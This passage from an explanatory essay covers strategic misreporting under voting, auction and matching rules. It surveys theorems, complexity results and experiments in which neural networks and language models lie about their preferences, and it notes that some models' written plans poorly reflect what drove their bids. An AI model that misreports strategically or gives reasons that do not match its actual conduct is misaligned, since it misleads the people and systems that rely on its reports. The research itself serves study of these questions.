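*A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) gives a lower bound on how often such blind lies succeed when there are three actions. It assumes each subagent is equally likely to hold any of the six rankings, independently of the others. A subagent's manipulation power is the probability that a random report gets it a better result than its true ranking would. In the example, the three manipulation powers add up to about 2.8%.

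A number *ε* measures how far a rule is from being a dictatorship or having only two outcomes. Turning the rule into a dictatorship would mean changing its choice in at least a share *ε* of the profiles, and each of the three actions wins in at least a share *ε* of them. The manipulation powers of all the subagents then add up to at least

*C* × *ε*⁶

where *C* is a positive constant, the same for every rule and every size of group. If the rule treats all actions alike, the power of *ε* improves from 6 to 2, with a different constant.

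The total therefore cannot approach zero as a group grows, although each member's part of it can. Under plurality, the share of profiles in which a given voter can gain by lying shrinks at least as fast as 1/√*n*, because one vote seldom matters in a large electorate. Friedgut and colleagues describe the constant *C* that their proof gives for the general bound as extremely low, so the bound gives no useful estimate for a small group, such as a firm with three departments.

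Their proof runs through independence of irrelevant alternatives.

1. Draw two profiles at random that agree on how every subagent ranks *a* against *b* but may differ on where *c* stands. The chance that the rule chooses *a* in the first and *b* in the second measures how much *c* affects the choice between them. This chance is at most six times the sum of the manipulation powers, so a rule under which lies seldom pay must be nearly independent.
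2. A nearly independent choice rule yields a set of pairwise comparisons that satisfies Arrow's independence exactly and seldom forms a cycle.
3. By quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem, such comparisons must be close to a dictatorship or must nearly always put one particular action at the top or the bottom. The original rule is then close to a dictatorship or to having only two outcomes.

The first step gives an approximate version of Satterthwaite's link between honesty and independence. Even a rule under which lies only rarely benefit the liar must come close to ignoring irrelevant alternatives.

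Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel extended the result to four or more actions for rules that treat all actions alike. They pick a profile and a subagent at random and shuffle four neighbouring actions in that subagent's ranking. With *n* subagents and *m* actions, the lie succeeds with probability at least *ε*²/(10⁹ × *n*⁴ × *m*³⁴). For three subagents and four actions, this guaranteed minimum is less than 1 in 10³¹. Theorists care about the bound because it falls only as a power of *n* and *m*, not exponentially. For two subagents and a rule that satisfies the Pareto condition, Dobzinski and Procaccia found the much larger bound *ε*/*m*⁸, which is *ε*/65,536 with four actions.

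Mossel and Rácz (2011), in *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality*, removed the requirement to treat all actions alike, which they point out can conflict with treating all voters alike. Under the firm's first rule, for example, if each department ranks a different project first, counting the departments equally leaves a three-way tie, and any fixed way of breaking it favours some project.

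All these theorems assume that every ranking is equally likely. Friedgut and colleagues observe that no such result could hold for every distribution of preferences, because some distributions might produce only profiles in which no subagent can gain by lying. This is true, for example, when the median rule is used to set a budget and all the subagents have single-peaked preferences. The theorems therefore rule out a general-purpose rule that almost never rewards lying, but they do not show how often a subagent in a particular firm would gain by lying.

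### How hard the lie is to find

In 1989, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick suggested that a voting rule could be safe in practice if nobody could find a profitable lie in time. They constructed a rule for which finding one is NP-hard. Computer scientists generally believe that no method can quickly solve every large case of an NP-hard problem. Bartholdi and Orlin then proved that finding a profitable lie is also NP-hard under the single transferable vote, a rule already in use.

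The same complexity can make the winner hard to compute, which would make a rule useless. Menton and Singh therefore survey a small class of rules under which the winner is easy to compute, but working out how to lie successfully is NP-hard for a group, even one of fixed size.

For a single liar, this protection depends on having many actions, because the number of possible rankings grows very fast.

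| Actions | Possible rankings |
|---|---|
| 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 |
| 6 | 720 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 |
| 20 | about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

With three projects, finance has only five false rankings to try. If it knows the other reports, it can run the firm's rule on each and keep the one with the best outcome for finance. A computer can do the same with six projects almost instantly. Members of a group also have to coordinate their reports, and Friedgut and colleagues cite rules under which working out how to misreport is NP-hard for a coalition, even with a fixed number of actions.

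NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case, and Procaccia and colleagues noted that lies may still be easy to find in almost every real election. Friedgut and colleagues cite several studies in which lies by groups were easy to find in typical profiles under particular rules. The bound by Isaksson and colleagues also implies that even trying random lies would succeed reasonably often by theorists' standards. But Friedgut and colleagues do not consider the computational defence hopeless, because real votes are not uniformly random and most of the opportunities to gain by lying might belong to a small fraction of voters.

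### Networks trained on partial information

A subagent that sees only part of the other reports faces a different difficulty, because several profiles may fit what it knows and require different lies. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, measured this by training more than 100,000 small neural networks, of 26 sizes, to vote strategically under eight voting methods. The elections had 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates.

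Each network received one voter's utilities for the candidates and one of six kinds of information about the electorate:

- the number of first places each candidate had
- the order of the candidates by first places
- the winner of each head-to-head comparison
- the margin of each head-to-head comparison
- the order of those margins by size
- the winner or winners if everyone voted honestly

The network then chose a ranking to submit. In training, Holliday and colleagues showed it which rankings would have been best in each simulated election. In testing, they measured the average gain over honest voting, as a fraction of the gap between the voter's favourite and least favourite candidates. The gain could be negative. They compared the networks with an ideal manipulator that saw every ballot and always submitted the best ranking.

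The Borda count was easy to exploit. Small networks learned to gain from it, and knowing who won each head-to-head comparison was enough. Instant runoff, the single transferable vote with one winner, was much harder to exploit. The ideal manipulator gained more from it than from several other methods, but the networks could capture only a limited part of that gain. When they knew only who would win if everyone voted honestly, they captured 30–40% of it.

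The Borda count and instant runoff both violate Arrow's independence, so the violation alone does not determine how easily a voter can learn to exploit a method. Under the Borda count, ranking a rival lower always takes points from that rival. Under instant runoff, the effect of moving a candidate depends on the order in which the others are eliminated, which a voter may not be able to work out from summary information.

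Minimax and Split Cycle resisted manipulation best overall. Split Cycle removes the weakest majority from every cycle and elects whoever is then unbeaten. Both methods elect the Condorcet winner when there is one, so a lie can defeat the Condorcet winner under honest votes only by creating a cycle. Holliday and colleagues infer that opportunities to do this are rare and hard to learn to exploit. Electing Condorcet winners is not enough by itself, though. Black's method also does so but uses the Borda count when there is a cycle, and it was highly manipulable too.

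Worst-case hardness was a poor predictor of whether networks could gain by misreporting. Nanson's method repeatedly removes candidates with below-average Borda scores, and manipulating it is NP-hard when the number of candidates can grow. Networks still learned to gain by misreporting under this method in two of the three models that Holliday and colleagues used to generate voters. In the third model, which placed voters and candidates at random on a plane, even the best networks could not gain by misreporting under Nanson's method, minimax or Split Cycle.

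As the number of candidates rose from three to six, the ideal manipulator gained more from lying, but the networks captured a smaller share of that gain. Under Stable Voting, a refinement of Split Cycle, a voter could gain little by lying when there were 11 voters but more when there were 10, because an even number allows exact ties between two candidates.

These experiments show that limited information does not reliably protect a small committee using the Borda count from misreporting. They are weaker evidence on whether subagents would discover the lies unaided, because Holliday and colleagues gave the networks the right answers during training. The experiments also let only one voter lie while the others were honest. If two networks each buried the other's favourite, they might do as badly as the four subagents who elected C.

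### People who lie when honesty is best

Under a strategy-proof rule, no one can gain by misreporting, but people may not notice this. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) cite Kagel and Levin's 1993 finding that people in second-price auctions tend to bid more than the item is worth to them. Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that some medical graduates misreport their preferences in the procedure that assigns them to hospitals, although the stakes are high and honesty is optimal.

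In 2017, Shengwu Li proposed an explanation based on obvious strategy-proofness. A procedure has this property if, at any point where a participant might depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of staying honest is at least as good as the best result of departing.

The auction for the consultant fails this test when the departments submit sealed bids. Suppose engineering values her at 8. If it bids 8, at worst it gains nothing. If it bids 12, at best it gains almost 8, because nobody else bids much. Bidding 8 is still a dominant strategy, since it does at least as well as bidding 12 against any particular rival bids, but engineering has to compare the two bids case by case to see this.

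In an ascending auction, departments don't need to make this comparison. The price rises, each department decides whether to stay in or leave, and the last one remaining pays the price at which its final rival dropped out. While the price is below 8, engineering gains nothing by leaving and cannot lose money by staying until 8. Above 8, staying can only lose money. The allocation and payments are the same as in the sealed auction, but the honest choice is easier to recognise.

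Even a simultaneous majority vote between launching and repairing fails this test, because an honest vote for repair might still end in a launch, and a false vote for the launch might still end in a repair. Random serial dictatorship, which draws participants in a random order and gives each the remaining item they ranked highest, also fails when participants submit their rankings in advance. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) cites two experiments with this procedure, in which only 60% of people (Li) and 40% (Kloosterman and Troyan) reported honestly. The procedure would pass if participants instead waited for their turn and then picked an item, since no other pick could be better than their favourite among what was left.

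Li also found that people bid better in the ascending format. Zhu and colleagues describe a later experiment by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that tested the format's features separately. Seeing the rising price and learning when others had left both helped, but bidding step by step had no significant effect of its own. The formal property may therefore explain only part of the improvement.

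These results mean that a firm can receive false reports even if its rule is strategy-proof. The chief executive would have to explain why honesty is safe or change how she asks for reports.

### Language models in auctions

Zhu and colleagues tested whether simpler procedures also help language models. Three copies of a model bid for an item, and each copy's private value for it was drawn at random between $0 and $49. The table shows how far the average bid in a sealed second-price auction, and the average price at which models dropped out of an ascending auction, were from the true value.

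| Model | Sealed bids | Ascending price |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

Unlike people, the models bid too little. In many of their written plans, they aimed to bid just below the value "to keep a profit margin", which makes sense in an auction where winners pay their own bids, but not in this one.

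Explanations also helped. Adding the statement that a bid determines whether the bidder wins but not what it pays reduced the average size of the error from $3.20 to $1.95, and laying out what happens after winning and after losing reduced it to $1.29. These two results are only suggestive, because neither is significant at the 5% level after correcting for all twenty prompts tested. Asking the models to consider what the other bidders would do raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. A bidder with a dominant strategy doesn't need to guess what others will do, but the prompt seems to have encouraged the models to act on such guesses.

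The models' explanations poorly reflected these changes. Bids improved after the statement about winning and paying, but none of the 600 plans written after it repeated its point. A composite agent that judged its subagents' honesty by their stated reasons could therefore be misled.

Zhu and colleagues chose older models because those models still made mistakes. In four newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, the average error was $0.03 under the standard description. But when the prompt described the winner's payment as a "price to win" set by the other bids, Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose to $8.70. In many of its plans, it correctly derived the best bid for a different auction, one where winners pay their own bids. The new wording did not affect GPT-5.

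### Language models in matching markets

Hoshino and colleagues studied matching, in which participants rank possible partners and a rule pairs them up. Five applicants, all copies of GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash, each submitted a ranking of five places. They knew everyone's preferences, which makes helpful misreports easiest to find. The experiment covered five rules, five sets of preferences and three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries), with 100 trials of each combination.

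One rule was deferred acceptance, in which each applicant applies to its favourite place, each place provisionally keeps the applicant it ranks highest, and rejected applicants apply to their next choice. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the applicants. This does not contradict the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, because each applicant cares only about its own place, which restricts its preferences over the full list of pairings.

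A variant called efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance cancels applications that displaced somebody else without helping the applicant, then runs the procedure again. This can give applicants better places, but can also sometimes let them gain by lying. Hoshino and colleagues compared the models' honesty with earlier results for people.

| Rule | Strategy-proof for applicants? | Honest reports from people | Honest reports from models |
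|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | About 55% | 95% |
| Efficiency-adjusted version | No | About 70% | 87% |
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 40–60% | 99–100% |

The first two rows use the same preferences and instructions for people and models. The third row is a looser comparison because the instructions differed. People were more honest under the rule that sometimes rewards lying, while the models were more honest under the one that never does.

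The models often misreported under the Boston mechanism, in which every acceptance is final. An applicant that fails to get its first choice may find its second choice already full, so it can gain by ranking a safer place first. Finance made the same compromise to stop the launch. Misreporting often got applicants a better place than they would have had if everyone had been honest, but under the efficiency-adjusted rule many misreports backfired.

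Some results did not follow the incentives. Under top trading cycles, which lets applicants exchange their priorities at different places, honesty is a dominant strategy, but Gemini was usually honest only 70–90% of the time. Honesty also varied with the setting, even when the preferences and procedures were the same. Averaged over all the rules, the models were honest 58% of the time in the job market and 62% in the two school settings.

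The models sometimes named the matching rule and its dominant strategy when the prompt had mentioned neither. They may therefore have reported honestly partly because of textbooks in their training data, and they might not report honestly under a rule that nobody has written about. Claude Sonnet 5's mistake in the reworded auction also suggests this.

### Telling a strategic report from a mistaken one

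Before calling a false report strategic, an observer has to know at least whether it could have benefited the agent that made it. GPT-4o's low bids in the second-price auction, for example, were false but could never have helped it.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) builds this check into a benchmark. A language model receives a true ranking, all the other ballots and a voting rule, then submits a ballot. A program tries every ballot the model could have cast, which is feasible because there are few candidates, and then classifies the model's ballot. The categories include the best lie, a less effective lie, a lie that failed although another would have worked, and a lie told when none could help. The benchmark has 600 elections under five rules, and the prompts ask for sincere, strategic, civic or expert voting. The paper provides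 baselines for interpreting language models' scores but does not report any such scores.

A lie that benefits an agent could still be an accident or a habit. A stronger test keeps the agent's preferences fixed, changes the rule and checks whether the report changes in the direction that benefits the agent. GPT-4o did badly on such a test. The share of its plans that involved bidding below its value was 66% when winners paid their own bid, 68% when they paid the second-highest bid and 60% when they paid the third-highest, although the best strategy differs between the first two rules. The matching experiments give better evidence of strategy, since the same models were almost always honest under random serial dictatorship and often lied under the Boston mechanism.

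But in all these experiments, the researchers gave a whole model its preferences, explained the rule and asked for a report. A part of a single system may have no description of the rule, no knowledge of the other reports and no way to choose a report for its effect. The subagents in Russell and Zimdars's agent had none of these. So a language model's skill at exploiting the Boston mechanism is not evidence that the model contains parts that exploit one another.

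Parts can learn to report strategically if their training rewards it, as the moral theories in Ecoffet and Lehman's work did under Nash voting. If a system wasn't built from separate parts with separate rewards, a researcher would first have to identify the parts and learn what each one prefers without relying on its reports. The researcher could then change the rule and see whether a part adjusts its report to get the outcome it prefers.
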